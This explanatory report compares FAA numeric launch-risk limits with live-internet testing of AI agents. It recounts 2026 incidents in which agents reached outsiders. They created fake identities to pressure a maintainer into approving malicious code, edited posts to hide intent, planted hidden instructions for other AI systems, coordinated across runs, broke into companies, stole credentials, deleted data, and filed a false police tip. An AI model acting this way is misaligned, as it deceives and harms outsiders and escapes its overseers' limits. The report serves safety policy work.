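# Numeric limits on harm to outsiders when AI agents are tested on the live internet

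## Live agent tests and the outsiders they have reached

A live-network evaluation is a test of an AI agent's abilities in which the agent can reach the real internet, either because the testers allowed it or because someone left a connection open by mistake. AI companies, government institutes and specialist contractors all run such tests. During 2026, several of the tests reached people and organisations that had no part in them, including the maintainer of a public software project, a security company, a platform for sharing AI models and the Philadelphia police. Rocket launches also put bystanders at risk without asking them, and launch regulators manage that risk partly by setting numeric limits, such as how much expected harm to the public a launch may carry and how reliable the system that ends a straying flight must be. Agent testing is a much younger practice, and most of what the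 public knows about its risks to outsiders came out between July and October 2026.

### What the testers do, and why they do it online

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a task. It chooses a step, carries it out by running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for many hours, whereas a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. In an account of its testing methods, the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), described agents as systems that can make longer-term plans and operate semi-autonomously.

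A capability test measures the best a model can do. In cybersecurity, the usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of secret data, the flag, on a machine and the agent has to break in and fetch it. The machine often sits in a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real organisation's. Developers want the results before they release a model so they can decide which safeguards it needs.

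Testers make these tests more informative, but also more dangerous, by giving the agent internet access and switching off the misuse filters. A human attacker downloads tools and looks things up, so an agent without a connection may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. The filters, which the companies call cyber classifiers, automatically block hacking requests in public products, and a test with them on would measure the filters as much as the model. Without them, and with internet access, the model is at its most capable and least restrained, often before release, when nobody yet knows its limits. The tests add to the risk because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and testers may repeat them thousands of times.

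A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. A *campaign* is all the runs that someone authorises in one decision, and it is the counterpart of a single rocket launch. A *third party* is a person or organisation outside the test that has not agreed to bear its risks. (AI companies call the outside firms that test their models "third-party evaluators", but those firms have agreed to take part, so they are not third parties in this sense.) An *out-of-scope action* is anything the agent does beyond what the testers meant to allow, which may differ from what they told the agent. AISI calls this an "unsanctioned action".

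Expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in fifty costs an outsider £1,000 and the rest cost nothing. The expected loss is £1,000 × 1/50, or £20 a run, and £2,000 for a campaign of 100 runs. No single run costs £20, but testers can use the figure to add risks together and compare campaigns. However, expected value doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A one-in-a-million chance of a £20 million loss also comes to £20 a run, but few people would think the two tests equally acceptable.

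### The AISI incident of July 2026

In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of seven models across the two ranges. Each run took place inside a virtual machine that separated the agent from the institute's other systems. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters, as it normally did in cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for 44.

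On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of the test machines. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and soon found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, software whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. The project was hosted on GitHub, a widely used software development website. The institute declared a security incident and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the out-of-scope activity had been going on since 25 July.

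The review that followed found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining five models took none. AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the total is not a count of separate incidents.

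That agent was trying to solve the exercise throughout. It looked into who maintained the open-source project, set up several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run something harmful, and it left hidden instructions where it reasoned that other automated systems might pick them up.

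Agents in different runs also interacted with one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with any other agent working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view, which appears to be the same leakage described from the receiving agent's side. GPT-5.6 Sol also opened accounts with outside services and, in its second action, put attack material meant for the simulated network on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. That setup failed, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that interacted with it. A tester who judged the risk one run at a time would have missed all of this, because the problem spread between runs through a public website.

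AISI offers several partial explanations. The task was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. But some agents that had all the instructions they needed behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had supplied the connection so that agents could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it to approach people.

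The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects outside the test. The lack of harm is weak evidence that the test was safe, because it depended partly on the caution of outsiders. The maintainer turned down the code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file in a secure, isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided thanks to human vigilance. Willison (2026) described the institute's responsibility more bluntly, writing on his weblog that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

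For earlier generations of models, AISI weighed the risks of open internet access against the benefits and found the trade-off acceptable. Its most useful admission is that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The judgment may well have been right at the time, but nothing in the process required AISI to reconsider it.

### Access by design, by mistake and by the agent's own efforts

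Other testing and internal use of agents also went wrong in 2026. The cases differ in how the agent got online, and each route calls for a different remedy.

AISI granted internet access on purpose, and Anthropic evidently did too, in a test unrelated to hacking. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to the police department's account in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), officers learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never passed on. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*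 reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October. The department reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this milder conduct into four kinds, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, or sidestepped the limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the conduct much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier that summer.

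Those break-ins happened because someone had left connections open by mistake. After OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 cyber test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents in these runs had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments belonging to Irregular, a security contractor. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, dating from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Irregular had also told OpenAI on 29 July about a similar case involving OpenAI's models.

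| Model | Outsiders reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (one run) | Third parties whom Anthropic has not named | The agent broke in after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | The agent took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that installed a malicious package, including a security company's scanner | The agent used stolen credentials to get further into the security company; the package stayed public for about an hour |
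| Anthropic internal research model (one run) | About 9,000 scanned targets, of which it broke into one company's application | The agent stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An OpenAI model | A real website that shared its name with the fictional target | The agent broke in and used credentials it found to operate the site |

In every one of these cases, the testers had told the agent that it had no internet access, and they believed this themselves. The word "misconfiguration" makes the cause of the error sound clearer than it is. A source told Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, one party provided the connection on purpose while the other mistakenly believed there was none.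 Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that Anthropic's models had not "escaped" from anything; they already had internet access.

In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the agents had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it thought this view too generous to the models. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until they gave it unambiguous proof, and then it stopped. In July Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but that model kept attacking in most of its restarts. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the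 researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. That last result is somewhat encouraging, but it would be rash to plan a test campaign on the assumption that the agent will recognise that it is in the real world and stop on its own.

In the third route, the agents obtain access themselves, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work offline, and mostly apart from one another, found weaknesses in shared internal infrastructure, first reached the internet in late May and began leaving each other messages. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of an application that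 a customer had placed on another cloud service, Modal. They targeted Hugging Face because of the test. Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI's first disclosure, reported that the models had correctly worked out that the platform held the solutions. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Tasks that the agent could not solve, or could not solve in the intended way, appear on all three routes. AISI's prompts were faulty. At Irregular, two of Anthropic's incidents began when the agent could not reach its fictional target and looked elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. This pattern comes from a handful of incidents, not a controlled study, but it suggests that checking that an exercise has a solution before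 starting it would be an easy precaution.

The worst losses in these cases, the stolen credentials and deleted records, came from tests that their operators thought were offline. A limit on harm that covered only tests with deliberate internet access would therefore have excluded them. For tests meant to be offline, the relevant probability is the chance that the agent can reach the internet anyway.

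### How access policy changed

Before July, AISI's cyber ranges had open internet access by default, and the institute described combining live access with disabled filters as common practice in the field. Its evaluation teams must now justify any internet connection. AISI is also building into its ranges the kind of finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations, so that an agent can reach little beyond what the exercise needs. The institute wants to limit the reach of any misbehaviour in advance because it believes good containment should not depend on the model behaving well. On 1 October AISI posted an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

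Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search first turned up suspicious transcripts, and later restarted them with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, sets out the rules it now asks every organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Cyber tests run offline by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. The tester also confirms that the challenge is solvable and states the limits of the exercise as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. If a test of an unreleased model needs an internet connection, Anthropic and the tester jointly assess whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

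Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic went further in October, after the false tip and the other cases on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI has also restricted internet access in its research infrastructure, and in August it promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for live access or lowered safeguards.

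Testers who suspend internet access still have to decide when to restore it. They connected models to the internet to make the tests realistic, since a model that looks harmless offline may be less so with a search engine and other tools. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the danger.

AISI's incident report, Anthropic's August rules and OpenAI's August statement on outside testing contain no numeric limit on harm to third parties, in money, people affected or probability. Anthropic requires that testers can "reliably" halt a stray run, but does not say how often a reliable system may fail. AISI called its old trade-off acceptable without publishing how much risk it had accepted. A written limit would have given the institute's staff something to check Mythos 5 against when it arrived, although the limit would not have updated itself.

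## How launch rules limit risk to the public

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. It lets an operator launch only if a calculation made beforehand puts the risk to the public below set numeric limits. Those limits are in section 450.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which belongs to Part 450, a set of launch and reentry rules that the FAA issued in December 2020. In March 2026 the FAA announced that all licensing would now take place under Part 450, which consolidates four older rules (FAA, 2026).

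### The limits in force

An operator may start a flight only if it meets all of the following limits, which come from the August 2026 text of *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A casualty is a person who is seriously injured or dies.

| Who or what the limit protects | What the operator calculates | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) |
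| Workers at neighbouring sites, as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any one worker at a neighbouring site | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by debris that could cause a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Critical payloads | Probability of loss of function | 1 in 10,000 |
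| Other critical assets | Probability of loss of function | 1 in 1,000 |

The limit for the public as a whole is an expected value, so a rocket exactly at the limit would injure or kill one bystander per 10,000 launches on average. Wilde (2019) points out in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* that an expected value is not a probability, since it could exceed one.

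The individual limit stops an operator from concentrating all the risk on a few people. Under the collective limit alone, one household beside the flight path could face nearly the full 1 in 10,000 while everyone else faced none. Because the individual limit is 1 in a million, at least 100 people must share the risk for the total to reach 1 in 10,000.

Both limits apply to the total risk from falling debris (inert or explosive), toxic releases, and blast waves strong enough to break distant windows. The FAA judges any other hazard case by case. The launch limits apply from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit, and reentry has separate limits of the same size.

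The collective figure excludes people in aircraft. The operator protects them by marking out airspace for aircraft to avoid, so that the chance of dangerous debris hitting a plane is no more than one in a million. Under section 450.133, the operator marks out similar zones for ships, using a threshold of one in 100,000 for dangerous debris landing on or near a vessel.

A critical asset is something essential to the national interest, such as a military installation or an intelligence satellite awaiting launch. Federal agencies decide which of their assets qualify, and the FAA accepts any designation the Secretary of Defense makes on national security grounds. The FAA can also set a stricter risk limit where it sees a need. Section 450.101 sets no numeric limit for ordinary private property.

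### Calculating expected casualties

A rocket can fail in many ways. It may lose thrust, explode on course, turn in the wrong direction or fail to drop a spent stage. For each failure mode and each area where debris might land, the analyst multiplies four quantities, then adds up the results:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × qᵢⱼ × Aᵢ × Dⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of failure mode i, and qᵢⱼ is the probability that debris from that failure lands in area j. Aᵢ is the casualty area, the ground over which the debris would seriously injure or kill anyone present. Dⱼ is the number of people per square kilometre in area j. Multiplying Aᵢ by Dⱼ gives the expected number of casualties if the debris lands in area j, and multiplying that by the two probabilities gives the average number of casualties per launch from that failure in that area.

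Operators estimate the probability of failure from flight history. They must use the outcomes of all the vehicle's previous flights, or those of similar vehicles if it has flown fewer than twice, and divide the total probability among the failure modes and phases of flight. For new rockets, this estimate is the least certain input to the risk calculation because they have little flight history.

To work out where debris might land, the operator first models the rocket's position and orientation along its normal trajectory, under the worst winds in which it would attempt a launch. It then simulates malfunctions, and for each cause it must determine how sharply the rocket could veer off course, how likely that malfunction is relative to the others, and where and how the flight would end. It must also account for the possible failure of the flight termination system.

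The casualty area depends on how the vehicle breaks up. The analyst needs to know the number, size, speed and drag of the fragments from each kind of breakup, and whether unburned propellant would explode on the ground. The area also depends on what people are sheltering in, because a roof may stop a light fragment but collapse under a heavy one.

Population data must show where people are at the time of the launch, and how many are indoors, in vehicles or in the open. An operator must tell the FAA how much of the total risk falls on at least the ten most exposed population centres, and on any other centre where the risk exceeds 1% of the limit.

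The product of four numbers is a simplification. The FAA's guidance on severe accidents, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), pairs groups of fragments with population centres. For each pair, it multiplies the probability of impact by the number of fragments, the chance that an exposed person becomes a casualty, and the number of people. Even this calculation leaves out some effects, such as a propellant explosion in one district that injures people in the next.

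Take a rocket with one failure mode that matters, with a probability of 0.005, or one in 200. Assume that this failure always brings debris down on land where 15 people live per square kilometre, and that the debris has a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometres, a square about 32 metres on a side. The expected casualties are

0.005 × 1 × 0.001 × 15 = 0.000075

This is three-quarters of the limit, so the launch passes as long as everything else that could go wrong adds no more than 0.000025. The launch also easily meets the individual limit. If the debris is equally likely to land anywhere in a region of 100 square kilometres, each of the 1,500 residents faces a risk of 0.005 × 0.001 ÷ 100, or one in 20 million.

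### Why a passing average is not enough

Expected casualties, like any expected value, can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large loss. A launch may meet the limit only because failure is unlikely, even if a failure would be a disaster in a city.

Part 450 therefore includes a second test, for what it calls high-consequence events. The FAA defines conditional expected casualties as the average number of casualties given that a particular failure has already happened. To get the figure, the analyst divides the failure's expected casualties by its probability:

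0.000075 ÷ 0.005 = 0.015

Multiplying the casualty area by the density, 0.001 × 15, gives the same number without using the failure probability, which the measure is meant to leave out. If an operator makes the rocket ten times more reliable, or just estimates that it is, the expected casualties fall to 0.0000075, but the conditional figure is still 0.015.

Section 450.101(c) gives operators three ways to protect people in areas that neither they nor a cooperating site control:

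- They can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, has conditional expected casualties above 0.001.
- They can use flight abort, which means ending a dangerous flight deliberately, under the rules of section 450.108.
- They can show that the vehicle is reliable enough from its record.

Section 450.108 then sets requirements for the termination system according to the danger. If the worst foreseeable failure has a conditional figure between 0.001 and 0.01, the system must meet the requirements of section 450.143. If the figure is above 0.01, the system must meet the stricter requirements of section 450.145. The example rocket, at 0.015, needs the stricter system even though its average is within the limit. If the same debris fell where only five people lived per square kilometre, the figure would be 0.005 and section 450.143 would apply. At one person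 per square kilometre, the operator would not need a termination system for this purpose.

With a failure probability of 0.005, the collective limit alone would allow a conditional figure of up to 0.0001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.02, twenty times the level at which Part 450 first requires protection. The allowed figure rises as the rocket becomes more reliable. Likewise, if a tester limited only the average harm from agents, then the less often the agents misbehaved, the more damage each instance could do without exceeding the limit.

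The exception for proven reliability is narrow. The FAA calculates that an operator would need about 87,000 flights without a failure to show, with only 50% confidence, that its vehicle is as reliable as a light aircraft. The agency expects that at first only the part of a flight when an aeroplane carries the rocket could qualify.

Section 450.110 also allows physical containment, which requires the operator to show that the vehicle lacks the energy to reach anyone. Wilde describes full containment as the preferred approach in any hazardous operation, but it is rarely possible in spaceflight because a rocket that can reach orbit can usually reach populated areas. Agent testers, by contrast, can in principle achieve it by running a test with no connection to the outside.

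### What the conditional test adds and omits

The FAA saw two problems with its older rules. For rockets that fly once, it required a highly reliable termination system whenever any hazard could reach a protected area, even if a failure would do little damage. For reusable vehicles, it reviewed the operator's hazard controls but set no explicit threshold for when a termination system was necessary. Wilde presents conditional expected casualties as a replacement for both approaches, and the agency expected the change to save the industry millions of dollars over five years. The new measure relaxed the rules for operators whose failures would do little damage, while also catching failures that are rare but severe.

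The thresholds come from aviation. The FAA examined 12,644 fatal accidents involving small fixed-wing aircraft in the United States between 1982 and 2019. Someone on the ground died in 117 of them, and the average was about 0.01 ground deaths per fatal accident. The 0.001 threshold is a tenth of that. The comparison is rough because the threshold applies to casualties predicted by a simulation, while the accident figure counts recorded deaths. The FAA estimates that ground casualties in aircraft accidents are about three times as common as ground deaths, so the launch threshold is stricter than the comparison suggests.

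But a light aircraft has a fatal accident on fewer than one flight in 100,000, while even the most reliable of the single-use rockets Wilde discusses failed about once in 100. Even if a rocket failure does no more harm than a plane crash, a launch is therefore much riskier than a plane flight, so the conditional test cannot replace the collective limit.

The calculation ignores any termination system, because its purpose is to decide whether the rocket needs one. The operator normally works in one-second intervals and simulates at least 300 failures for each failure mode in each. The result should be below the threshold with 75% confidence.

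Short intervals matter because a long average can hide a dangerous moment. Suppose a rocket spends two seconds of a 200-second flight phase passing a town. A failure during those two seconds would have a conditional figure of 0.05, and a failure at any other time would hurt nobody. If failure is equally likely throughout, the average over the whole phase is 0.0005, which passes. But the figure for the two seconds alone is five times the threshold for the strictest standard. An agent tester who averages harm over a whole campaign could miss a single dangerous task in the same way.

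Operators must also include every "reasonably foreseeable" failure, no matter how low its probability. The FAA defines this as any failure that a methodical assessment of the entire system would identify, and it does not count brainstorming as methodical. An operator therefore cannot leave out a grave failure by calling it too unlikely to consider. But the rule does not help when the assessment misses a failure. AISI's assessment, for example, did not foresee that agents would use their connection to approach people.

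Conditional expected casualties are still an average, so a figure of 0.001 could reflect a tiny chance of hundreds of injuries. The FAA accepts a risk profile instead, which plots the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. Adding up those probabilities gives the expected casualties, and the shape of the curve shows how much of the total comes from large accidents. A risk profile can take much more work to produce.

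Conditional expected casualties also count only injuries and deaths, but the measure is meant to prevent a wider range of high-consequence events. In the FAA's guidance, these include massive toxic exposures, extensive damage to property or the environment, and harm to national security or foreign policy.

### Amendments proposed in 2026

In August 2025 an executive order directed the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider Part 450, and the FAA has since proposed several changes. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial* describes five proposals of 6 October 2026. The proposals include combining three safety analyses into one submission and giving operators more freedom to show that another method is equally safe.

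Three further proposals, published on 9 November, concern high-consequence events and would not change the collective or individual limits. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that none is in force and that comments close on 9 December.

One provision applies to vehicles that fall out of orbit naturally. An operator could skip the conditional calculation by showing that the vehicle would break into pieces too small and scattered to injure several people at once. The FAA considers this equally safe because the debris spreads over very large and mostly empty areas. Another provision would let an operator switch off the ability to abort during one phase of flight and restore it for a later one.

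The remaining proposal addresses a disagreement over how to calculate a risk limit. Section 450.108 also requires operators to set their abort rules so that conditional expected casualties stay at or below 0.01 when a rocket leaves its course. Casualties could come from the debris of an aborted flight or from a stray rocket that nobody stops. According to Jspace News, the FAA found that some applicants calculated the two separately while others counted only one, despite its guidance. The new wording would require one averaged figure for both outcomes, for each failure mode in each significant period. Professional analysts had interpreted the same threshold differently for years, and a limit for agent tests could cause similar confusion if it doesn't state exactly what to include in the calculation.

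On the same day, the FAA corrected six errors and inconsistencies in its regulations, and it says the corrections change no obligations. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that the agency plans a broader overhaul of its licensing framework in 2027.

### How 30 in a million became 1 in 10,000

The FAA took its first collective limits from the US Air Force, which ran the federal launch ranges. They allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from debris, 30 from toxic releases and 30 from distant blast effects. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under its limits, the Air Force decided it could safely allow 100 per million for the three hazards combined. NASA also adopted a limit of 100 per million that year. The FAA proposed the same change in 2014 and adopted it in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016).

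The total permitted risk rose only slightly, since the earlier limits for three hazards, 30 in a million each, already added up to 90 in a million. But an operator could now use the whole allowance on one hazard, so the permitted risk from debris alone more than tripled.

The FAA also began to state the limit to one significant figure, arguing that the calculations were too uncertain to support more. A calculated risk of 149 in a million therefore rounds down to 1 in 10,000, and the launch passes. The agency expected the change to save the industry and itself $8.3 million to $16.7 million by avoiding unnecessary delays and removing the need for waivers for launches with risks between 90 and 149 in a million. The consultancy ACTA objected to the rounding but accepted a higher limit. Most of the nine parties that commented supported the rule.

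The FAA said it chose the new figure to match other agencies' limits, because it had more experience of commercial launches, and because its old limits hindered some commercial flights that NASA wanted to send to the International Space Station. The Air Force's experience is evidence that a looser limit is safe, but the waivers and the space station flights show only that it was convenient.

Even the Air Force's experience with 5,000 launches is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each launch had carried a risk of exactly 30 in a million from a given hazard, the expected total from that hazard would have been 0.15 casualties. If the true risk had been three times as high, the expected total would still have been under half a casualty, and the most likely result would still have been no casualties.

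The FAA used this reasoning to refuse a request from the rocket company Orbital Sciences for a "more realistic" individual limit based on past launches. The agency answered that, at a risk of one in a million, it would expect a few thousand launches to pass without a casualty, so that record did not justify relaxing the limit. It did distinguish between the two cases, because government launches had rarely been predicted to exceed the individual limit and there was little experience of flying above it.

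The FAA also has an argument for the level of the limits that does not depend on the launch record. Wilde writes that the limits amount to less than 1% of the annual risk that American pedestrians accept, and that the aim is to keep harm to the public rare. The comparison shows that the risk is small next to everyday risks. It is less helpful on consent, because pedestrians choose to walk and benefit from it, while someone under a flight path may gain nothing from the launch.

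### The safety record

As of 2019, no space launch from the United States had caused a casualty among the public, according to Wilde. In 2016 the FAA called the record "flawless" and credited an interdependent set of safety requirements that included the individual limit. The record is therefore evidence for the whole system, including evacuated areas, closed airspace and termination systems, and cannot show how much the numeric limits contributed.

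Under Part 450, even an operator with a good record must compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. AISI had no such step when it kept open internet access as the default for successive generations of models.

Section 450.101 limits the risk from each launch but sets no annual total. Flying, an aviation magazine, reports that the FAA licensed more than 200 commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year. If 200 operations all ran at the collective limit, they would produce 0.02 expected casualties a year, or one every 50 years on average. According to Ryan, the agency forecasts 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, which at the limit would produce one expected casualty a year. Most operations should fall well below the limit, so these figures are upper bounds. But the limit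 was set when launches were rare, and the total harm it permits grows in proportion to the number of launches. Wilde notes that the FAA intends to re-evaluate its criteria periodically to account for how often rockets fly.

On 16 January 2025, the upper stage of SpaceX's Starship broke up during the rocket's seventh test flight, and debris fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands, outside the airspace that the FAA had closed in advance. Air traffic controllers held some aircraft on the ground and slowed or diverted others. Nobody reported an injury, and the only confirmed damage on the islands was minor and to one vehicle. The casualty count for the accident was therefore zero, since it excludes property damage and flight disruptions.

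## Deciding what counts as harm, and to whom

Launch analysts count casualties. According to *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a chapter from a book on the safety of space operations, American analysts define a casualty as anyone with an injury at level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (virtually unsurvivable). A level 3 injury heals but requires a night in hospital.

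The agent tests of 2026 did no harm by the launch measure, which counts casualties. AISI and Anthropic report no injuries, although agents stole credentials, deleted records and lied to people. Almost any test campaign would meet a limit that used this measure unchanged.

### What an agent can do to outsiders

The 2026 incidents, including those that AISI and Anthropic disclosed, provide an example of every kind of loss except injury.

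| Kind of harm | Example | What a tester could count |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | An Anthropic research model read credentials from an exposed debug page and broke into a company's application | Organisations entered |
| Exposed data | Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data | People whose records the agent could read |
| Damaged software | Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems | Systems affected |
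| Money | Claude worked around restrictions on data behind a token or a fee | Lost fees and clean-up bills |
| Wasted time | Philadelphia police had to trace a false tip about a murder | Hours of outsiders' work |
| Deception | Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve its code | People the agent tried to deceive |

An attack unrelated to AI testing shows how an intrusion could lead to injury. Cybersecurity News Digester reports that in late July 2026, Iran-aligned attackers reached internet-exposed industrial controllers at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They changed passwords to lock out the operators and disconnected controllers from the network. Some plants went down temporarily, and staff kept the water safe by working manually. An agent that scans thousands of addresses, as Anthropic's research model did, could come across similar equipment.

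The tester also has to decide what counts as one instance of harm. In Anthropic's incidents, four runs hit the same company, while one run put malicious code on 15 systems. If the tester counted runs, the first case would look four times as bad as the second. Counting the people and organisations affected makes more sense.

Failed attempts should count too. The maintainer refused the agent's code, so a tally of completed attacks would leave out the most serious incident in AISI's test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) divides this type of attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. A workable place to start counting is the creation of a fake identity, which the paper treats as the first stage with effects outside the test.

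### Converting everything into casualties

A tester who wants a single limit needs an exchange rate between injuries and other harms. Governments already use one, called the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table of values now runs to 2025, gives $14.2 million as the current American figure.

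Injuries count as fractions of the value of a life, which is set at $14.2 million. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, lists the fractions in its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025*. A serious injury (level 3) counts as 0.105 of a life (about $1.5 million), a severe one as 0.266 (about $3.8 million) and a critical one as 0.593 (about $8.4 million). The agency then adds medical bills, lost productivity, property damage and traffic delays. By its figures, the average large-truck crash costs $49,398 if nobody is hurt and about $15.2 million if someone dies, so about 308 crashes without injuries cost as much as one fatal crash.

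The same method would give an agent test a total in *casualty-equivalents*, in which every loss is expressed as a fraction of one casualty. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* includes a value for travel time, which is a precedent for counting wasted time. With a single total, a tester can compare campaigns that risk different kinds of harm and can't hide a large overall risk by spreading it across many categories.

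However, the exchange rate is partly a policy choice. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value for children in 2023, the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The rate has also risen over time. The Transportation Department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012, so a limit fixed in casualty-equivalents would now allow 56% more financial damage than in 2012. Part of that increase comes from inflation and the rest from growth in real incomes.

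### One campaign under both designs

The alternative is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm. The FAA's launch rules do this to some extent. They limit the chance of disabling a satellite separately from the chance of injuring someone, and never convert one into the other.

Suppose a tester plans a campaign of 100 runs with live internet access and makes the estimates below. All the figures, including the limits, are invented, except the value of a serious injury.

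| Harm | Estimate for the whole campaign | Expected cost | Separate limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 1 in 20,000 chance of one | $75 | 1 in 10,000 chance | Pass |
| Exposed data | 1 in 50 chance of exposing 300 people's records, at $100 each | $600 | 10 people on average | Pass (6) |
| Wasted time | 1 in 10 chance of costing outsiders 40 hours, at $50 an hour | $200 | 10 hours on average | Pass (4) |
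| Clean-up | 1 in 50 chance of a $10,000 bill | $200 | $500 on average | Pass |
| Deception | 1 in 5 chance of deceiving one person, at $250 | $50 | 1 in 100 chance | Fail |

The expected costs total $1,125, which is 0.000079 casualty-equivalents when divided by $14.2 million. The campaign passes if the tester borrows the launch limit of 0.0001 as an example. It fails under separate limits, because the chance that the agent deceives somebody is twenty times what the tester allows.

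The single total hides the deception because $250 is a low price for it. If the price were $2,000, the campaign would fail under both designs. There is no obvious market or official figure to base the price on, so the result would depend on the tester's guess.

The total also depends on the dollar value assigned to one casualty. The calculation above uses the value of a death, but launch rules count a level 3 injury as a full casualty. If the tester divides by the $1.5 million value of that injury instead, the same campaign comes to 0.00075, more than seven times the limit.

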